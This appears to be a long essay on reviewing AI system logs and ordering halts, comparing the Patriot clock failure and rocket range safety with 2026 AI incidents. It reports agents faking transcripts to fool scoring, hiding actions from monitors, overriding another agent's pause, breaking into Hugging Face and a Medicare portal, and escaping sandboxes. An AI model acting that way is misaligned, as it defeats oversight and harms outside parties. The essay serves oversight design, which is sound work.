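On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It wounded 97 people, and no Patriot missile was fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, which was guarding the air base, did not fire because it had been running for over 100 hours without a restart, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office.

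When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that patch of sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 bits of it. It therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds at every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times:

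3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so it travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriots had no built-in data recorder. American commanders refused to use portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used them on their Patriots and gave the data to the US Army. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, learned from these recordings that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

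The office knew that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so simple arithmetic would have put the limit at about 20 hours, but nobody did the calculation. Army officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other units were not running their Patriots for eight hours at a time.

Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a correction was coming. The office did not specify how long was too long, because officials presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for the shift to matter. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

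Restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If Alpha Battery had restarted every eight hours, it would have been off for 12 to 18 minutes in those 100 hours. Six batteries were protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so they could probably have taken turns restarting. A working radar would have given the crew a chance to fire at the Scud, though they might still have missed.

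The Israelis made the recordings, and the Patriot project office in Huntsville could have used the data to work out how long the system could run before it needed a restart. The crew could restart it but didn't know that they needed to. The Patriot malfunctioned but did nothing outside its authorised scope, so this was not a loss of control. An AI project could still fail in the same way if the people reading its logs sent operators a warning that gave no numerical limit or instruction.

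### What to record and who keeps the copy

The American commanders' worry was reasonable, because a recorder that can crash a weapon is a hazard. The usual solution is to build the recorder in from the start and connect it so that data can flow only from the weapon to the recorder. Engineers can then test the two together.

For the fuel-convoy agent, the record should include:

- the orders it received and what it had permission to do at the time
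- the model's version, its tools and any change to either
- the depot reports and other data it used
- every booking or message, as logged by the service that carried it out
- what the duty officer saw on her screen, what she ordered and when
- any period for which data are missing

The fourth item would have shown the live bookings that the duty officer could not see on her screen. Eurasia Review's article argues that a model's own account cannot prove that its behaviour was authorised or that an intervention worked, so operators need records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions. People's memories also need to be checked against records. Tapes from the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, contradicted what some of its crew had reported.

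American rules cover part of this list. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's software instruction requires records of AI use, including model versions and significant datasets. These records would help an investigator find out which model wrote a faulty line of code, but not what an agent did with its permissions at a given time.

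A record is also of little use if the system can change it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. METR found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the fakes it detected were small tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR could not rule out subtler fakes.

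People can also destroy evidence when they make sensible repairs. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the package service that its agents had been abusing, which erased the messages they had left there. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI saved the later messages on 20 July, but by then agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages much, but can't be sure.

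A military programme should copy the record before repairing anything. The main copy should be kept outside any network the AI can reach, in storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. Someone who doesn't work for the programme manager should hold a second copy. The supplier can have a working copy, since its engineers will often be the quickest to spot a technical fault, but it should not hold the only copy.

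### What to read in full and what to sample

Some parts of the record deserve a full reading every time. They include any session (one run of the system on one task) in which someone tried to stop the system, any attempt by the system to use a permission it did not have, any gap in the log, and the first sessions after an update. The reviewer will have to sample the rest.

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 contains an unauthorised act. The chance that *n* random sessions include at least one is

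1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

With 1,000 sessions, the chance that at least one contains such an act is about 9.5%, so a reviewer who reads them all and finds nothing has learned very little about acts this rare. For a 95% chance, she needs about 30,000 sessions, a figure obtained by reversing the 3/*n* bound from safety testing. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. If she fails to recognise half of the acts when she sees them, she needs 60,000 sessions.

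Some real incidents are much easier than others to find by reading runs at random. In a UK AI Security Institute test described by Eurasia Review, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a reviewer who read about 35 random runs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. When Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, only six contained a break-in, so a reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 at random for the same chance of finding one. Random sampling works well for common faults and gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are.

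The reviewer can improve her odds by reading more of the sessions where she expects trouble. At OpenAI, these would have been the longest ones. If, to use invented percentages, the longest 5% of sessions contained 80% of the unauthorised acts, the rate among them would be 1 in 625, and reading about 1,900 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such act. Her guess about where to look might be wrong, so she should still take a smaller sample from the other sessions.

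Software can screen every session. Suppose a system runs 1 million sessions a year and 100 contain an unauthorised act. If a screening program catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary sessions, it also produces about 10,000 false alarms.

| Method | Sessions a person reads | Unauthorised acts found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | About 1 of 100 | Misses rare acts |
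| Automated screening alone | None | 90 flagged, among 10,000 false alarms | Nobody knows which alarms are real, and the program may miss acts unlike those it was built to find |
| Reading every flagged session | About 10,100 | Up to 90 of 100 | About 111 of every 112 flags are false, so reviewers stop expecting to find anything |

Reading the flagged sessions is clearly the best use of the same number of hours, at least with these numbers. But the ten acts that the program missed are among 990,000 sessions that nobody plans to read, and a random check of 1,000 of those would have about a 1% chance of finding one. Testing the program with planted examples takes less work. If testers add 60 sessions with unauthorised acts to the record and the program flags them all, its miss rate is probably below 5% for acts of that kind. This test doesn't measure how often the program misses tricks that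 the testers haven't thought of.

### How METR examined the agents' messages

METR and Redwood had two main sources for their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and METR reassembled them all into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them to work out which agents had started what.

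OpenAI chose the transcripts by keyword, first searching for signs of the break-in and then running a fuller search for the message board's address. A keyword search can miss relevant transcripts without anyone knowing, so METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the author of each among the transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Tracing all 100 messages would put the missing share below about 3%, so a sample of this size can support that conclusion. Many transcripts had small gaps, however, and METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the activity.

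The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but it could not question the research model behind most of the attack. It also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask the company for any further data.

AI did most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Automated screening can miss relevant transcripts. A sweep for faked commands found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of them but missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board.

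GAO had a much smaller problem to investigate at Dhahran, and more freedom. From June 1991 to January 1992, its staff interviewed officials and read the army's own analyses, then checked them by examining the Patriot's program code and repeating the key calculations. GAO discussed the facts with Pentagon officials but didn't send them a draft to review, whereas OpenAI could redact METR's report. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash.

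Speed also matters, because a commander deciding whether to fly tomorrow's missions can't wait eight months for a report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR suggests that a narrow first investigation could establish basic facts before a full one looks for causes in the training. The commander could use the first report to decide what to switch off, and leave the question of what caused the incident to the second.

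### Why written reasoning is an incomplete record

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It can be very useful to a reviewer. Without it, Anthropic would have had trouble showing that one of its models knew it was attacking a real company, and METR could not have learned why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face.

But the reasoning is text that the model produces, and it may not include everything that led to the action, because some of the computation happens inside the neural network and never appears in words. A model may also write differently if it expects somebody to read the text. OpenAI's agents tried to make their transcripts look honest to the scoring program, yet planned the deception openly in their reasoning. METR isn't sure why they assumed that nobody would check the reasoning, and another model might not make the same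 assumption.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection and wants auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, and that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that pushed the model to evade. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist is "deeply worried" by the trend towards reasoning that is harder to monitor.

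A reviewer should therefore use the system's written reasoning to find leads, but not to clear the system. If the fuel agent writes that it is about to ignore an order, she should investigate at once. If it writes that it has cancelled the bookings, she should confirm this with the haulage firm. If a supplier's next model writes less, or does not show its reasoning to customers, reviews that rely on that reasoning will become weaker even though nobody has changed the procedure.

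### Classified records

To read a classified record, a reviewer needs a security clearance and a reason to see that particular material. This makes a targeting system's log hard to review, because it mixes secret images and intelligence with ordinary technical data, such as model versions and error messages. The engineer who could recognise the fault may work for the supplier and lack the clearance, while a cleared officer may not understand the error messages.

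The programme could give the engineer the technical data without the images. The engineer could often find a broken connection this way, but could less often explain why the model mistook a bus for a missile launcher. At least one technically skilled reviewer needs access to the full record, and the programme should arrange this before fielding the system, because a security clearance can take months.

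A military reviewer could write up the results in two versions, as METR did. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. In the public report, METR paraphrased some of the excerpts it was not allowed to quote and put the paraphrases in brackets to distinguish them from quotations. The military reviewer's full report would be classified, and a shorter one for people without access would have visible gaps and a statement on the cover about what is missing. The reviewer, not the programme manager, should judge whether the missing parts would change the conclusion.

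Operators may need very little of the secret material. If the army had wanted to hide that the Patriot data came from Israel, it could still have told every battery to restart after eight hours.

### How a finding reaches someone who can act

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicines as part of its training and testing. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some of the data, the agent found a way around the block. The portal held no patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

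| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team wrote up the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email in a daily check | 84 |
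| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefed the responsible minister's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it | 92 |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in California. It also quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government.

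More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI's security team documented the breach. The team found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a review of billions of earlier runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send an email. Its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), concedes that the company should have responded better. Services Australia acted much faster, but the portal stayed online for more than five days after the email arrived.

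The email was also wrong, or at least out of date, in stating that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials. A briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this statement. Later that month, OpenAI listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia was right to check its own logs against the company's account. A defence ministry that receives a similar notice should do the same before telling a minister what an agent did or didn't take.

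The UK AI Security Institute needed far less time with its 122 runs. It detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and within an hour had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The institute was running the tests itself, so no company had to report the finding to a government.

A military reviewer should have the name and telephone number of an officer with authority to halt the system, and of a deputy who can act at night. When she reports a problem, her message should identify the system and version, describe what happened and what is still unknown, and recommend something specific to switch off. It should say whether the system exceeded its authority, whether people failed to contain it in time, or whether she cannot tell because data are missing. If nobody acknowledges the message within a set time, it should go automatically to the next person in the chain of command.

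Australia plans to require companies to report harm caused by AI within a set time. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, which included this requirement. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies should get some protection from penalties if they report promptly, although the length of the reporting period was still unclear. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach would have shortened the 29 days but not the 54.

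### Pressures on the reviewer

A reviewer who has closed a hundred false alarms is likely to close the next alarm quickly, much as officers come to approve targets without checking them. This gets worse if her manager counts how many she closes each day. If she starts missing examples planted to test her, the manager should give her fewer sessions to read.

The reviewer may also be junior to everyone who wants the system to keep working. A first assessment by junior staff can go unchanged as it moves up the hierarchy. Services Australia's staff rated the impact of the Medicare breach "low" on 15 September, the minister's briefing repeated this three days later, and the deputy prime minister eventually called the impact relatively minor. Staff made the rating while they were still investigating. It may well have been correct, but a low rating gives senior people little reason to ask for more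 evidence. A reviewer should be able to mark an incident's impact as "not yet known" without having to defend this as if she were accusing someone.

The supplier can influence a review without intending to. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depended on the company's records, model and free credits. It had to take the company's word for some things, including that the transcripts were unredacted, although it saw no sign of redaction. A defence programme could easily be in the same position if only the supplier's software can open the logs. Its contract should require the supplier to give the government the raw data in a format that other software can read, and should pay for a competitor's model to screen at least part of that data.

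Fear of causing a delay can also keep a reviewer from reporting a problem. Installing a software change on a Patriot meant shutting it down for one or two hours, and the army changed the software six times during the conflict. An engineer who wanted another shutdown would have needed to be quite sure that it was needed. In an AI project with a fielding date, a reviewer who reports a vague suspicion could hold up hundreds of people over nothing, so she may wait for proof and tell herself that she is being careful.

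It would help to require the reviewer to log how many sessions she read, how she chose them and what she could not open. A report of "no unauthorised acts found" could be based on 30,000 sessions or on 50. Even after 1,000 randomly chosen sessions with no unauthorised acts, as many as 1 in 333 sessions overall could still contain one. The officer who decides whether to continue should see that figure next to the finding.

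## Ordering a halt and deciding whether to resume

At 02:00 a reviewer discovers that the fuel-convoy agent is making unauthorized bookings, and she calls the duty officer. The call will help only if the officer is allowed to stop the agent, has a working switch and can supply the depots some other way. If all this has to be arranged during the night, the trucks may leave before the agent is stopped.

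By November 2023, according to Eurasia Review, 47 states had endorsed a US-led declaration in which they promised to be able to disengage or deactivate military AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not itself give the duty officer a way to do this.

### What a halt needs

A written halt order for the fuel agent might look like this:

- When to stop: the agent makes a booking outside its permissions, repeats an action after a refusal, or leaves a gap of more than ten minutes in its log
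- Who stops it: the duty officer or her deputy, acting alone
- What stops: the agent's account, the booking service's account and every job still in a queue
- How she knows it worked: the haulage firm reads out its own list of live bookings
- How the fuel gets through: two clerks plan convoys by telephone, as they did in the last exercise
- Who restarts it: the commander and a safety official from outside the programme, together, once they know the cause

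Someone has to write the conditions for a halt before the test starts, because once it is running, staff can find an innocent explanation for almost any warning sign. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff did not see even an unauthorised message board as a reason to stop. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to develop fixed triggers for such cases, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

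The officer should be able to act alone because a mistaken stop usually costs a few hours and her superiors can reverse it in the morning. They may not be able to reverse the results of a mistaken decision to wait. (The supplier might want a switch as well, which is a matter for the later discussion of who should be able to stop a project.)

The hardest part is stopping work that the agent has delegated. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes OpenAI's solution, a central service called Control Room. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room. Once staff stop a job, Control Room denies permission, and the output ends within 35 seconds. The stop isn't immediate because the software stores each permission for a short time. OpenAI built this into its shared infrastructure,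 so a stop doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

If Control Room fails or someone attacks it, the models stop too. That is a good rule for a laboratory, but on a battlefield an enemy could disarm a whole force by jamming the service. A military version might therefore have to let systems continue with a short list of safe actions. Control Room also can't recall a message that an agent has already sent, or stop a program the agent has left running on somebody else's computer.

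Other agents can undo a halt as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it might be about to do unauthorised damage and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board and set a six-minute deadline.

Confirmation that a halt has worked has to come from a source other than the person who ordered it. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. That report was wrong for six days, until staff found one more version still running with little traffic on 29 July and shut it down.

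### The timing test

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop can break if information arrives late, if people cannot make up their minds, or if they act at the wrong moment. For a halt, this gives a simple test:

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time to harm

Timing starts when the system first exceeds its authorised scope, and harm means the first serious, irreversible damage. Eurasia Review's version also includes the time to confirm that the intervention worked. This matters because an officer whose first attempt to stop the system fails needs enough time to find out and try again.

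Suppose a truck leaves two hours after the agent books it, and nobody can call it back. The duty officer checks the haulage firm's list every two hours. She needs 10 minutes to decide, and the firm needs 15 to freeze the account. A wrong booking waits an hour on average for the next check, so the average response takes 85 minutes, which is within the two-hour limit. But a booking made in the first 25 minutes after a check waits more than 95 minutes, so the truck leaves before the account is frozen. If wrong bookings are equally likely at any time, this happens to about one in five. Checking every 90 minutes would stop them all with at least five minutes to spare.

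A programme should report its slowest response times as well as the average. It should also measure response times when staff are tired, the network is poor and the system is busy.

### The British test runs of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real public software project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

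The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July and were detected between just over two days and three and a half days later, depending on the hour they started. The response then took an hour, about 2% of the total time at most, so a stop that took effect in 35 seconds would hardly have shortened the total. AISI had relied on general security monitoring, which detected the activity afterwards. It is now introducing monitoring that runs during a test and can block an action.

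Whether AISI passed the timing test depends on what might have happened before 28 July. Its investigation has found no real-world harm, so in that sense it stopped the runs in time. But harm was avoided partly because people outside AISI were careful. A maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, even though the agent had invented people to argue for it. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. If the maintainer had accepted the code before the alert, stopping the runs would not have removed it from the computers of people who had installed it.

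The agents also left things online. One had posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI had to ask GitHub, which hosted the project, to help remove what was left.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. That delay was a decision to continue by default, and AISI's quick response on 28 July does not make up for it.

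OpenAI's July incident looks much worse on the same test.

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised action | 25 July | 8 July, after tests restarted |
| First serious damage outside | None found | 11 July, at Hugging Face |
| Alert that led to the stop | 28 July | 19 July |
| Stop complete | Within an hour of the alert | 29 July |

OpenAI had just over three days between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data. The company took eleven days to detect the problem, so even stopping the agents immediately on 19 July would have been eight days too late to prevent the leak. On 27 June its monitoring had worked in time, but the company made the wrong decision.

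OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something suspicious. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. With Control Room's 35 seconds, the total is just over an hour. OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would pass the test easily, but the company has improved its detection methods with hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

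An hour is also too long for some military systems. At the pace officials claimed for Maven in Iran, about one target every three minutes, forces would attack about 20 targets in that hour.

### The range safety officer

Rocket engineers have faced this problem since the 1940s. In May 1947 a rocket from the White Sands range in New Mexico flew the wrong way and crashed near Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. A large rocket can endanger a town within seconds of going off course, which leaves no time to confer. American launch ranges therefore give a range safety officer the power to destroy a rocket in flight.

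Before the launch, safety analysts mark the areas that debris must not reach and work out which flight paths would threaten them. The officer tracks the rocket and, if it crosses one of the limits, sends a radio command that sets off explosives to break it up or end its thrust. The officer works for the range, not for the team or company launching the rocket, and does not need its consent to send the command. American rules require the destruct system to have a design reliability of at least 99.9% at 95% confidence, the same bound that 3,000 tests without a failure gave for the air base's gun.

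The officer also has instructions for missing data. Analysts calculate the shortest time in which the rocket could leave its normal path and endanger the public. If tracking fails for longer than that, the officer has to assume the rocket is a danger and end the flight. This is how Rocket Lab lost its first Electron rocket, launched from New Zealand in May 2017. The company's investigation found that the rocket had been flying normally, and that a contractor had misconfigured the ground equipment receiving its data.

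The armed forces follow the same practice when they test missiles. In November 2023 the US Air Force destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific after something went wrong during a test launch.

A computer on board the rocket now does much of the officer's job. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The computer compares the rocket's position with the limits and, if the rocket crosses them, sets off the explosives without waiting for a command. It reacts faster than a person, and the range needs less equipment and fewer staff on the ground. People still make the important decision, but they make it before launch, when they approve the limits.

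An automatic system can still take too long to work. During Starship's first full test flight in April 2023, the computer set off the charges meant to destroy the rocket, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Analysts can calculate where a rocket might fall because its path follows known physics, but nobody can calculate where an agent with a dozen software tools might cause harm. Even if a programme lists the networks, accounts and targets that are off limits, the agent may cause harm through a permitted one.

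A rocket is also a single object, so nobody has to search for a second copy after it breaks up. Unlike a rocket, an AI agent might interfere with the system meant to stop it, even without any wish to survive, because a monitor can get in the way of its task. METR and Redwood found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The switch therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, and testers should have other agents try to reach it.

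The biggest difference is that halting a defence system during an attack may get people killed, while destroying an uncrewed test rocket wastes money. The armed forces make a similar distinction with their own missiles. They fit destruct systems for test flights but not on the nuclear missiles they keep on alert, partly because an enemy might find a way to trigger the destruct systems.

The range safety model thus seems to suit training and testing, where a programme could copy nearly all of it: written limits, and an officer from outside the project who can act without the project's consent. In combat, a commander will usually need a less drastic option than destroying the system.

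### How much to stop

| Measure | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one run | A single task | Other runs of the same model, and anything the agent left behind |
| Withdrawing permissions | Some actions, such as booking trucks or using the internet | The rest of the system's work |
| Pausing training | Changes to the model | Every version already in use |
| Ending a project | Training, testing and use | Copies, and other models that learned from its output |

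Stopping a run causes little disruption and works well when a fault is confined to one task. It does little to correct behavior that comes from the model itself, as OpenAI learned when new agents rebuilt the message board a day after testing resumed. In military use, withdrawing permissions is often the best first step. The fuel agent could still calculate routes while people make the bookings, so the unit would lose some time but keep the service.

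A pause in training leaves earlier versions of the system in use. If the army pauses work on next year's fuel agent because the model has learned to deceive its testers, units will go on using this year's version, which may have learned the same thing. The programme manager should have to decide both whether to resume training and whether units should keep using the current version.

Ending a project is rarely completely final. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and models derived from it. It has locked the weights (the numbers that make up the model) in restricted storage and continued its work on other advanced models.

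### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

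OpenAI's halt was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and tests were continuing, while the largest planned ones were still on hold. Before a job could resume, it had to move to a more isolated environment with wider monitoring. For its largest run, OpenAI also wanted "more evidence of alignment", but gave no figure for how much would be enough.

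The second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. An AI monitor caught it. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and set teams of agents to break out of its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents found, cut training off from the internet and improved its shutdown systems before resuming on 1 October.

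These tests were a much better basis for restarting than the repairs of early July, which agents had got around within about a day. But OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still have been a route that was difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to the flaws they had reported when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

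It is hard to tell who at OpenAI made these decisions, including who approved restarting training on 1 October. In August, the company's technical report still listed "Clarify decision rights" as a task, including the rights to pause work and to approve resuming it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model advances from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

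The most useful change may be to require developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, as OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed during the second pause. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It admits that they cannot yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Even so, under this rule a run would no longer continue just because nobody had stopped it. Control Room already requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent.

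ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, an outside evaluator, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR can report before the run ends, its findings could affect the decision to continue.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. According to TechCrunch, the company said the decision was independent of any safety incident. A fixed delay is easier to plan around than OpenAI's pauses, but it can end before anyone has learned whether the next model is safe. A military programme should attach a condition to the date, such as a set of escape tests the new model must pass.

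### The vote in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses a model named Agent-4 to do most of its research. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, but they have no proof. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The safety team wants to return to an older model, while others warn that a Chinese company is only about two months behind.

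The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes to continue. Staff make quick changes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, investigators find the missing proof, and the company replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can read.

A story cannot show how a real committee would vote or what would happen next. Agent-4 was written as guilty, so the cautious committee members turn out to be right. In reality, the same signs might come from a harmless fault, and a committee that slowed down might never learn whether it had needed to.

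The committee's process is more instructive than the scenario's endings. The committee meets when the evidence is already in dispute, with no earlier rule for how much evidence is enough. If it orders a halt, several members would have to give up a lead they have worked for. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would reverse the burden of proof by requiring staff to show that the alarm was false in order to continue. It would not help much with slow, ambiguous evidence like the scenario's, which nobody could settle in 30 minutes. A committee facing that evidence could at least set its conditions for resuming before anyone attempts a repair. Those conditions should not include the disappearance of the warning signs, since a model may have learned to hide them.

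### The case for continuing

The rival in the scenario reflects a real worry that pausing lets competitors get ahead. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It wants common standards so that companies which take more precautions do not fall behind. Hostile armies would find it much harder to agree on such standards, and harder still to verify compliance.

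How much a pause matters depends on its length. If a rival were two months behind, an 11-day pause would use up less than a fifth of the lead, and a six-week pause about 70%. A defence ministry that refuses to stop for a few days because of a rival is probably exaggerating the danger. A ministry facing a six-month halt has a serious argument against stopping, especially if the rival is about to field something the ministry's forces cannot otherwise counter.

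Forces may also need the tool that day. If drones are approaching the air base, switching off the gun because of a gap in its log could kill more people than the fault would. The commander might reasonably keep it running, warn friendly helicopters to stay away and restrict the directions it can fire in. Her case for keeping it on would be weaker if the base had known about the fault for a month and never practised defending itself without the gun.

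False alarms are the strongest everyday reason to continue. Rocket Lab lost a working rocket to one, and an enemy who knew the conditions for a halt could cause them on purpose. A rough calculation helps to decide when a halt is worthwhile. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of stopping and *H* the harm that stopping would prevent, then a halt makes sense when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

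Suppose a real failure of the fuel agent would do 50 times as much harm as stopping it for a day. The officer should then stop it if the chance of a real failure is above 2%. In the earlier example of automated screening, only 90 of about 10,090 flags were real, or 0.9%, so halting the whole system at every flag would do more harm than good. But suspending only the agent's right to make bookings might do a tenth as much harm as a full halt and prevent the same failure. The threshold would then be 0.2%, so she should suspend that right at every flag while somebody reads the log.

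People who want to continue can always lower the estimate of the harm from continuing, so someone outside the programme should set it before the first alarm. When the calculation favours a halt, the officer may still keep the system running because she knows something about the battle that the calculation leaves out. If she does, she should record her name, her reason and the hour when she will decide again.

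## Four earlier defence cases: who knew, who decided and what followed

Officers have seldom left a signed reason for keeping a dangerous system running, but investigators and historians have worked out what people knew when they decided to continue with some older defence projects. Four of these cases are useful here: the first atomic bomb test, an airliner shot down by an American cruiser, two friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries, and a British patrol aircraft that caught fire in flight. None involved modern AI, although the cruiser and the Patriots were highly automated.

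### The Trinity test, 1945

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had asked whether such a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the idea was that the heat would make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world.

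The physicists later worried mainly about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. But very hot air also contains loose electrons, which give off radiation, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Whether the fire spreads depends on a ratio that the physicists called the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

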